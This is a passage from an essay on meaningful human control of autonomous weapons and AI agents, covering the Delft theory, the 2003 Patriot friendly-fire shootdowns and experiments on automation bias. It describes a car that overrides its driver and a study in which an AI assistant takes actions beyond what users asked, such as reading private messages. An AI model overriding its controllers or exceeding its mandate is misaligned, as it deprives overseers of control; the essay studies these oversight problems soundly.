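Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a *proximity scale*, from a driver's intention to steer, through her plans for the journey, to the laws and values of her society. They sketch a simple policy in which a car obeys the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, John's car is driving him home on autopilot when he passes a wrecked car. He knows he should stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and steps on the accelerator. The wheel spins loosely, the pedals stop working,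 and the car pulls over by itself and tells him to put on his safety vest.

John has an override that does not work, like the operator in version C. Yet on the Delft theory, his car may be under *better* human control when it does not follow his command, because it is responding to the legal duty to rescue, which is society's reason rather than John's. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't advocate such cars, and they accept that reasonable people will disagree about whose reasons should take priority. But the story shows that, on their view, a system can be under human control even when it overrides the person at the controls.

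### A well-behaved weapon that nobody can stop

Suppose engineers gave the battery flawless software, so that it would never fire at an airliner, and removed the cancel button. The commander understands what it can do and accepts that she will answer for it. Tracking and tracing both seem to hold, but no one can stop the battery once she has switched it on. Many people would call it trustworthy without agreeing that anyone controls it.

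A defender could point out that the 2018 theory presents tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so a weapon might meet both and still not be under control. But the Delft group has not consistently treated the conditions as only necessary. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that meeting both gives people a more meaningful kind of control. In *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues call their theory a "control philosophy, not an operational control theory", and base control mainly on how closely a system's behaviour covaries with its controllers' reasons, and less on any causal link between them.

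However, the same article contains a scorecard for tracing that makes a high score depend on operational control. It rates four things on a six-point scale: whether anyone exerts operational control, whether a human is involved, whether that person can understand and use the system, and whether they understand their moral responsibility. Each item takes the score of the person who rates highest on it, and the lowest of the four scores is the result. A battery that nobody could operate would score at the bottom on the first item, and no amount of understanding could raise the result. The scorecard was made for cars, which someone can usually take over, but it is still the group's own measure of control.

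A better reply than counting conditions is to ask what happens when the commander's reasons change. Suppose she learns that the next missiles carry nerve gas, which an interception would spread over a nearby town, so she would now rather let them hit the empty airfield. If the battery fires anyway, it does not respond to her reasons. If it holds fire because she tells it to, then somebody can stop it after all. It might also hold fire because its own sensors detect the gas and it works out what she ought to want. But then it responds to the facts rather than to her reasons, since it would do the same if she had never heard about the gas.

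*Human Control* (2023), which defines control over AI systems mathematically, proves a related point. A system that shuts down whenever its user's present values call for it can still get in her way if those values change. A system that follows her instructions to shut down protects her better, but only if she stays vigilant, and a lapse can leave her worse off than if the system had been off. An unstoppable weapon can't follow an instruction to shut down, and the operator in version B isn't vigilant.

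### Which reasons, and whose?

Whether the flawless battery counts as controlled depends on what "reasons" means in the tracking condition. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the condition is ambiguous between motivating and normative reasons. A *motivating* reason is a consideration a person takes herself to be acting on. A *normative* reason actually counts for or against an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. A commander who shells a village for revenge has a motivating reason to do it and strong normative reasons not to. Veluwenkamp finds that others in the debate had something close to motivating reasons in mind, and argues that meaningful control requires a system to track normative ones.

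The choice affects the theory's answer to a second complaint, that "control" has come to mean nothing more than good behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci invited this complaint in 2021 by describing meaningful human control in terms of systems "aligned with the relevant human reasons and capacities". The 2018 theory has a good answer. Suppose that, to carry out an unlawful attack, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, that weapon is under meaningful human control. It responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she is plainly to blame. They add that their theory does not in itself safeguard against evil controllers.

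That answer works only if tracking concerns motivating reasons. If a weapon has to track normative reasons, the war criminal's obedient weapon fails the condition, while the flawless battery passes it without taking orders from anyone. Control would then be very close to good behaviour, with tracing the only other requirement. Motivating reasons therefore give a better theory of *control*, though Veluwenkamp may be right that diplomats want a standard that a war criminal's weapon would fail. Tracking motivating reasons also brings back part of the veto, since the people in charge need some way to communicate a change of mind to the weapon. A radio link to the commander might be enough, and she would not have to approve or watch each launch.

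Veluwenkamp also objects that we cannot use tracking to identify who is in control or who is responsible if normative reasons are the same for everyone, as some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold. On these theories, if sparing the airliner makes the world better, that is a reason for the operator, the commander and a stranger in another country alike. A battery that responded to this reason would be responding to everybody's reason.

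Baum, Kiener and colleagues reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that the relevant reasons come with a person's role. Even if everyone has a reason to spare the airliner, the commander has a duty to guard against shooting it down because she commands the battery. Tracking can then identify her in particular. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases in which someone occupies such a role. Armies assign roles more carefully than most organisations, so the limit matters little here. But a role only determines who should answer for the weapon, and doesn't give that person any influence over it.

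One could also accept that good behaviour is what we want and stop asking who is in control. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that autonomous machines leave gaps in responsibility. They argue that some harms are nobody's fault and that we can blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. They think the real problem is to build machines whose level of risk is morally acceptable. The flawless battery would easily pass that test. This is a clear standard for buying weapons, but it does not settle whether the operator controls them.

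### A human decision close to each attack

Some years before the Delft theory appeared, Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell set a stricter standard for autonomous weapons. They insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack, which amounts to requiring a human in the loop. None of the four operators does that. Even in version A, the operator only lets attacks go ahead.

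Mark Roorda argues nearly the opposite, that an autonomous weapon can be under sufficient control with nobody involved at the moment of attack, if its commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure such as NATO's. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* likewise treats it as a mistake, after a strike has killed civilians, to look only at the operator, because the designers and the planner who sent the weapon into that area had earlier opportunities to control it.

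Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a controller need not be close to the attack in space or time, but they object that he trusts existing procedures too much. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before deploying such a weapon, including whether an enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off at once if conditions changed. A busy commander may be unable to assess all this, even when ordered to.

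The example of the reflexive button-pusher shows that a decision close to the attack is not enough for control, but it does not refute Asaro's view that such a decision is necessary. To refute that, the Delft philosophers need earlier decisions to keep the weapon's behaviour in line with people's reasons when it fires. This works only while the surroundings stay roughly as the commander expected. Her instructions may stay valid for weeks over an empty desert, but only for minutes once airliners start to cross the area. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that if a robot of 2018 attacked in an unstructured environment without human supervision, the attack would not be under meaningful human control. They disagree with Asaro only about weapons that can handle such environments. Anyone who thinks it wrong in principle to leave killing to a machine, as the Holy See has argued, will side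 with Asaro however good the weapons become.

A compromise is to vary the required human control with the situation. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes how Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* does this with "if–then" rules. The "if" part covers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part sets the human control required. The desert battery might need only geographical limits, while the one near an air route might need a supervisor with enough time to judge each target.

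### The veto in work from 2025 and 2026

Calvert, who also works at Delft, objects that one leading framework for weapons considers only the operator and ignores everyone whose earlier decisions shape the attack. Much of the group's recent work is about cars, including Suryana's *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026). Writers on weapons often use the group's phrase, "meaningful human control", for something the group thought insufficient. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) defines it as a relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions". The article recommends replacing it with "command", partly because it seems paradoxical to build an autonomous weapon and then restrict its autonomy to satisfy a control requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of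 this, since in their theory a commander's reasons can count even when no one intervenes.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) puts a number on the veto. It proposes a score for a state's control over a cyber weapon, with these weights:

- understanding the system, 0.25;
- predicting its actions, 0.25;
- overriding it in real time, 0.30;
- having time to intervene, 0.10;
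- auditing its decisions afterwards, 0.10.

The weights are illustrative, and the required score rises with the civilian character of the target. If we scored the missile battery, rating each item from 0 to 1 and giving full marks for whatever works, version A would get 1.00. Version C would lose the override and get 0.70. Version D would lose only the time to intervene and get 0.90, although its operator could not pick out the airliner for cancellation and so, like the operator in version C, could not save it. Version B might also get 1.00, because the items measure what the state is able to do, not whether anyone is watching. Adding the scores works poorly here because an override is worth little without the time to use it. Taking the lowest score, as the Delft scorecard does, would suit a veto better.

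Within the Delft theory, Baum and colleagues come closest to giving the veto a definite role. They write about AI agents in general, mainly using the example of a software secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. Approving every reply would save her little work, but if she only looked at weekly totals, she would notice too late that the secretary had been turning her students away. They propose that she set out purposes, limits and values in advance, inspect the results and revise her instructions. She would also specify *escalation triggers*, conditions under which the agent must stop and hand a decision back to her.

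In the missile battery, the commander could order the system to refer to the operator any target that flew at an airliner's speed or along a civilian air route. Instead of watching 500 routine launches, the operator would get a handful of doubtful ones. She would still have just ten seconds, so in version D the referral would help only if the system also held its fire until she answered. She would then be in the loop for those few targets.

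## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases the screens showed an incoming enemy missile, and soldiers could have prevented the launch. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado probably decided to fire, but the officer who triggered the second launch may not have known he was doing so.

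### Two ways to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two soldiers sit at screens. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is "in the loop" and must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the operator is "on the loop" and can only halt one. The crew can also abort an interceptor in flight, so they can still veto an engagement after launch, unlike the crew of the invented battery at the airfield.

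Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where targets are much easier to misidentify. Early studies suggested that its automatic rules were too "brittle" for aircraft, meaning they coped badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army first told crews not to use that mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to stop Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which left too little time for human approval. They switched to automatic, and the Army ended the war confident in it. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is all-or-nothing, giving operators few chances to influence an engagement under way.

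### How an aircraft became a missile on the screen

The Patriot's computer classifies an object by how it flies and by other features, including whether it answers an electronic challenge called *identification friend or foe* (IFF). A working device on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The crew sees the computer's conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review (2005). An operator can also call up details such as an object's speed, according to *Blue On Blue* (2004) by Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with a Patriot unit during the war.

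The Tornado, which was descending to land, met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered many different missiles from around the world. The board thought they should have been fitted to the weapons Iraq was known to have.

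Broad criteria are especially risky when most of the objects in the sky are friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, crews would have seen about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, more than four-fifths would have been wrong. These error rates are hypothetical, but they show why crews could learn little from Patriot's success against all nine real missiles about whether to believe the next symbol.

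The Army had warnings of problems with Patriot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of tests had revealed classification errors, but that the Army did not use this knowledge in training or tactics. Riggs cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion and that nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. He also watched soldiers in Kuwait nearly fire at a Navy F/A-18 before an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in and shouted at them not to shoot.

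Crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the Ministry of Defence's words. Hawley quotes an American version that adds "without question". The Army's own investigators criticised training that consisted of "rote drills" and judged the weapon too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. Control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

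### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw the symbol of an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, got no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The battery could have used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

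Sources disagree about which mode the battery was in. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, states that it was in semi-autonomous mode and that an operator authorised the engagement. The British account fits this, since it describes a crew who had to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was in "autonomous mode", but in the British summary operating autonomously means working without a direct link to headquarters, not firing automatically. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", and Hawley blames both accidents on the Army's reliance on the automatic mode. He also mentions an automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Perhaps the battery fired automatically at ballistic missiles but still needed approval to fire at an anti-radiation missile, which would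 reconcile the accounts.

The British board and Hawley also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The board put it at about one minute, and Hawley at under ten seconds. A press report in the AI Incident Database (2004) called it a "split-second decision" by an inexperienced crew, although the board found the crew fully trained. The board's and Hawley's figures may measure different stretches of the same event, but neither source explains when its count begins. The difference matters because the board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, since its flight path was changing and the computer would have reclassified it.

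If Scharre is right about the mode, the crew had more than an ability to intervene, since the Tornado would have survived if they had done nothing. But they were not very ready to intervene, because they lacked the information to see that the symbol was wrong and had learned not to doubt it. If the object had been a real missile, they would have seen the same symbol, received no reply to the same challenge and fired in the same way. Their launch order was therefore not a check on the computer's classification. In his later book *Army of None*, Scharre argues that people cannot be an independent safeguard once they have ceded their judgement to the machine.

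Of the four versions of the missile-defence operator, version D is the closest to the crew that fired on the Tornado, since both have too little information. The match isn't exact, because the operator only lets launches happen in all four versions, whereas this crew ordered one. The operator in version D also has no time to wait, but by the British timing the crew could have waited for a better classification. Waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Still, the crew had a way to find out more, and their training discouraged them from using it.

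The case also suggests that acting does not always give a person more control than not acting. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado gave an order, but their judgement did not distinguish a friend from an enemy. The judgement of the attentive operator in version A determines whether an airliner survives, even though she does nothing.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher to "ready". Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look before each engagement.

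On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back from a mission over central Iraq. Riggs, relying on unnamed Army sources, reports that the screens of a battery called Echo showed a highly credible ballistic missile. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking it, and the computer displayed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo's position. The battalion's command centre saw the same track. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the war, found that these matching reports made everyone more confident. The reports were much weaker confirmation than they seemed, because the same fault could mislead several radars at once.

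Hawley writes that the tactical director at the battalion command centre then ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. Scharre gives a similar account. Riggs's sources say the missiles launched before anyone could check the target's speed.

The Post, by contrast, reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's statement, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, is less definite. Central Command said that the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", that two interceptors were launched, and that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. It also said that the staff had to launch quickly, so they may well have intended to fire soon. The statement does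 not establish that anyone had yet decided to fire, and it is consistent with Hawley's more detailed account.

It is also unclear what the radar had detected. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley wrote the same in 2007, but in 2017 he described the missile track as a phantom caused by electromagnetic interference. On this account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. Scharre considers this possible but says the reason remains unclear. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which makes the events almost impossible to reconstruct. If the track was a phantom, neither the computer nor the operators selected White's aircraft as a target.

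The tactical director could have prevented the launch, since it would not have happened without his order. But he thought of the order as a step *before* the decision to fire. His judgement that a missile was coming shaped the outcome, though not through a decision to attack. He readied the launchers intentionally, but on Hawley's account he did not intentionally fire them. He resembles the person in Di Nucci's example who calls a number without knowing that it belongs to a friend.

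The tactical director's mistake is closest to the one in version C, though none of the four versions describes it. He thought that his order would only prepare a launch, but it caused one, whereas the operator in version C thinks that her button will stop a launch when it does nothing. Both are wrong about how a command is connected to the launcher, and an attentive person can make that mistake as easily as a careless one.

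Once the interceptors were in the air, the situation became more like version D. White's father told reporters that the interceptors destroyed his son's aircraft less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time, someone would have had to realise that the launch was a mistake and abort it. Instead, the crews believed they had destroyed a missile, and Riggs describes them as euphoric.

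### Two crews that held their fire

About 100 miles to the south, officers at a battery called Alpha saw their system reclassify a second F/A-18, flown by another pilot in White's flight, from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Riggs reports that the officers had orders to launch but waited to look more closely at the flight data, and the aircraft survived. They had more time because they were further from the front.

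The next day, Echo's screens showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on their own, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. Riggs's sources believed the symbols were friendly aircraft.

The two crews held back for different reasons. Alpha's officers looked for evidence about a particular target, and might well have fired if it had been moving at a missile's speed. Echo's crew had stopped trusting the symbols in general, although seeing fifteen at once was suspicious in itself. Such distrust protects friendly aircraft, but it might also have kept the crew from firing at real missiles if there had been any among the fifteen. The comparison suggests that Patriot crews could exercise judgement when they had a few more seconds and a reason to doubt the screen, but it is weaker evidence than the official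 findings because Riggs does not name his sources.

| Incident | Could someone have prevented the launch or hit? | Were they ready to recognise a mistake? | What did their judgement contribute? | Closest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Yes, by waiting or not firing | Hardly | An order to fire, but no independent check | D, except that they acted and may have had time to wait |
| F/A-18, before launch | Yes, by leaving the launchers on standby | Hardly, and the director misunderstood his own order | An order to prepare, which started the launch | None; C in reverse |
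| F/A-18, after launch | Yes, by aborting within seconds | No | Nothing | D |
| Alpha battery | Yes | Yes | A check that spared the aircraft | A, except that they held back a launch rather than cancelling one |
| Echo battery, next day | Yes | They doubted every symbol | A general refusal to fire | None |

### Automatic weapons on ships

Warships carry similar weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun and the Navy's Aegis combat system alongside Patriot as weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human. The Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles that are already close, so its supervisor may have even less time than a Patriot crew. As with the ship in Miller's example, how much that matters depends on whether friendly or civilian aircraft are nearby.

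On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes Central Command describing it as an apparent case of friendly fire. That description doesn't include the firing mode, the time available or who gave the order, all of which we would need to match the ship's crew to any version of the supervisor.

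### Blame and repairs

Central Command found that the Patriot crew had shot down the Tornado in "perceived self-defense", had followed its rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). No one was disciplined. The British board found several causes, including the computer's criteria, the Patriot crew's training, the aircraft's route and its faulty identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system.

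After the F/A-18 investigation, a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports, however, that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Both can be true, since a recommendation need not lead to punishment. Hawley thought the reprimand unfair. He accused the board of hindsight bias and pointed out that the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

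The board apparently blamed the director for an unused veto rather than for the order that caused the launch. To justify that, it would have to show that he could have judged soundly in the seconds before impact. The board believed the evidence was available, but quickly checking the target's speed would have helped only if the radar was following a real aircraft, because a phantom might have appeared to move like a missile.

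The standby order that followed the Tornado accident added another button to press but no information about the target. It could have helped if commanders had used the pause to investigate before readying the launchers. In the F/A-18 case, the order gave the tactical director a new way to start a launch by accident.

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. This added a second judgement but took time, and Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. The rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage, so nobody learned what harm the restriction would have done.

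Other changes added information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) describes satellite radio and data links between battalions and higher headquarters, and software to identify and track aircraft more accurately. The reviewer of the British inquiry recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board asked for repairs to the American IFF system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over major actions. Better identification would leave crews fewer false alarms to resolve, although none of these measures could slow an incoming missile.

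The Army also taught operators to question the computer's classification. But during 2006 tests of new software and a larger command centre, Hawley saw simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 "all-too-frequent[ly]". In 2017 he still considered training too short, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode.

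That conclusion fits the Tornado crew, but Alpha battery is evidence that it doesn't fit every Patriot crew. Hawley's doubts go beyond training. A general responsible for Patriot asked him how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers sustained vigilance an unrealistic demand, partly because of laboratory research into attention and trust in machines. In his experience, officials considered the requirement for "positive human control" met by little more than a "warm body" at the control station, which is all that the operator in version B provides.

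## Experiments on people who supervise machines with a veto

Hawley thought it unrealistic to expect soldiers to stay alert through hours of boredom. Researchers can test claims like this by counting how often people who could stop a machine notice that they should. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, whether an overseer catches an error depends on how easy the error is to detect, how capable she is of detecting it, and how well her means of intervening work. A wrong target is hard for the missile-defence operator to detect in version D, she is in no state to detect it in version B, and her button doesn't work in version C. An engineer can find a broken button without an experiment on people, so the research is mostly about the problems in versions B and D.

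### Approving an action or cancelling it

*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) reproduces a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan devised in the 1970s for how much a machine does by itself. At level five, the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves. At level six, it gives her "a restricted time to veto" before it acts. Researchers call the need for approval *management by consent*, which puts a human in the loop. They call it *management by exception* when the supervisor steps in only if something goes wrong, as with the missile operator's veto.

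Requiring an operator's consent seems safer than a veto if the operator falls asleep, because the machine can't act without approval, but operators who are awake can still approve the wrong action. *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots, who flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often missed these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have refused. They did worst when the automation was at fault, and were most likely to miss its errors when it did more than they expected.

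Requiring approval therefore protects against an absent supervisor better than against a mistaken one. The operator in version B would stop every launch if the battery needed her approval, unless she habitually pressed "approve" without looking. The operator in version D still couldn't tell which launches to refuse.

Dekker and Woods studied management by exception in air traffic control. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a future system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when necessary. The participants then had to resolve simulated incidents together, such as a cabin losing pressure. Stepping in early was hard for controllers to justify, because it held up traffic, and hard to do, because it added to their work. But if they waited, they had to take over in the middle of a situation that might already be getting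 worse.

Supervision is difficult partly because a supervisor has to judge both whether there is a problem and how well someone or something else is handling it. Dekker and Woods recall a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors couldn't tell whether the automation was already correcting a fault, so they often didn't intervene as the fault got worse. An operator who sees a notice that the battery will attack an airliner may likewise wonder whether the software is about to correct itself. If she has only a veto, she can't safely wait to find out, because the interceptor will launch in the meantime.

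Neither experiment gave the same people the same errors under both arrangements, so neither measures how many more errors a supervisor would catch with one than with the other. A more recent experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), varied how often people had to give approval. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group had to approve or block every action, and blocked 60% of those seven. For another group, an AI model let eight of the necessary actions through, so people had to decide only on the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. That group blocked 54% of the seven.

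The people who approved everything spent about eight seconds on each decision, and those with fewer decisions spent about twelve, without visible improvement. Some approvals were probably sensible, though. For example, almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach only because nobody had asked for the call.

### How readiness fails

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The operator in version B risks an error of omission. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001), a review of research, reports that as automation took over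 the flying, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to step in when they should have.

Reliable machines make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." A supervisor who has seen 499 correct targets has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and so has little reason to look hard at it.

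Even supervisors who check the machine may check the wrong things. Olson explains that pilots of highly automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments but check particular ones to confirm what they expect, so they tend to miss anything else the automation does. For example, when a pilot selects a different landing runway, some flight computers delete all the altitude limits for the descent. Pilots don't expect this, so they often don't check for it. Similarly, an operator who expects missiles from the north might confirm that a target is coming from the north and never consider whether it could be an airliner.

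Supervisors who are paying attention and trying hard to intervene can also fail because they don't understand what the system is doing. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya in Japan accidentally switched on a mode in which the autopilot climbs away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land and couldn't work out why the aircraft resisted them. They didn't realise in time that they needed to switch the autopilot off, and its design did not let them override it by pushing on the controls. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

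Lack of time adds to all these difficulties. Mary Cummings, an American engineer and former Navy pilot, studied operators who follow Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight and redirect them when circumstances change. These operators have more power than the one at the missile battery because they can redirect a weapon as well as call it off. In her simulation, a map showed the missiles and targets, and a time bar showed how long each missile had until it hit its target or ran out of fuel. In another experiment, in which people planned Tomahawk strikes, time pressure made them use the automation significantly more often but did not significantly change how they went about solving the problem.

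When people short of time turn to a machine, its advice may be at its least reliable. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* explains that designers cannot anticipate every condition, so algorithms that work well in ordinary cases can give misleading advice in unusual ones. In a mass attack, the operator has little time to judge each target, and the battery may face combinations of objects that its designers never tested.

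### Following a machine's advice

The largest military experiment on automation bias involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked them to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer. Some were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and others that testing was still under way.

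Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Their willingness to follow an AI rose and then fell with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background would switch 20% of the time, people with somewhat more 25%, and those with the most 16%. These figures cover both good and bad advice. Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, because participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than guessing.

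Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, people could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI gave wrong advice in those rounds, the civilians changed their answer to match it an estimated 18% of the time and the cadets 8%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the gap. So may the Army's selection of cadets, or greater familiarity with AI, since the cadets took the test three years after the civilians.

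Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include those in which people had already given the right answer and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that either group distrusted the AI.

People deferred far more in an experiment that simulated drone strikes. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot, which had told them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer, and had to decide whether to fire a missile. They were right 72% of the time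 at first. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 54%.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The 58% covers only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant, whereas the figures for cadets and civilians cover all wrong advice, including advice that matched a participant's own mistake. Holbrook's participants also couldn't see the mark again, while the cadets could check the aircraft against the guide. Perhaps people rely most on a machine when they can't check it. If so, the operator in version D is especially likely to defer to the battery, even though her attention never lapses.

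People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An operator who can only cancel attacks could not make that mistake, though out of distrust she might cancel an attack on a real missile. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several objected that a computer doesn't understand morality. But they were describing their own reasoning, and Holbrook's participants might have described themselves in the same way.

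These results are hard to apply to a supervisor with a veto. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people decided before they saw the machine's choice. The missile operator sees the battery's choice first, which may make it harder for her to disagree. Kahn and colleagues also note that they could measure only errors of commission, while the operator's characteristic mistake is to do nothing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most experiments on overseeing AI as artificial checking tasks, and notes that research on how people oversee it in real settings is only beginning.

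### What 500 attacks without a veto can prove

If nobody has tested the operator, the inspector at the airfield might try to judge the operator's readiness from the log of 500 launches and no cancellations. Suppose the inspector doesn't know how many targets were wrong. Let *p* be the share of wrong targets and *c* the share of those that a ready supervisor would catch. If a ready supervisor never cancels a correct attack, and the targets are independent, the chance that she cancels nothing in *n* attacks is (1 − *pc*)ⁿ.

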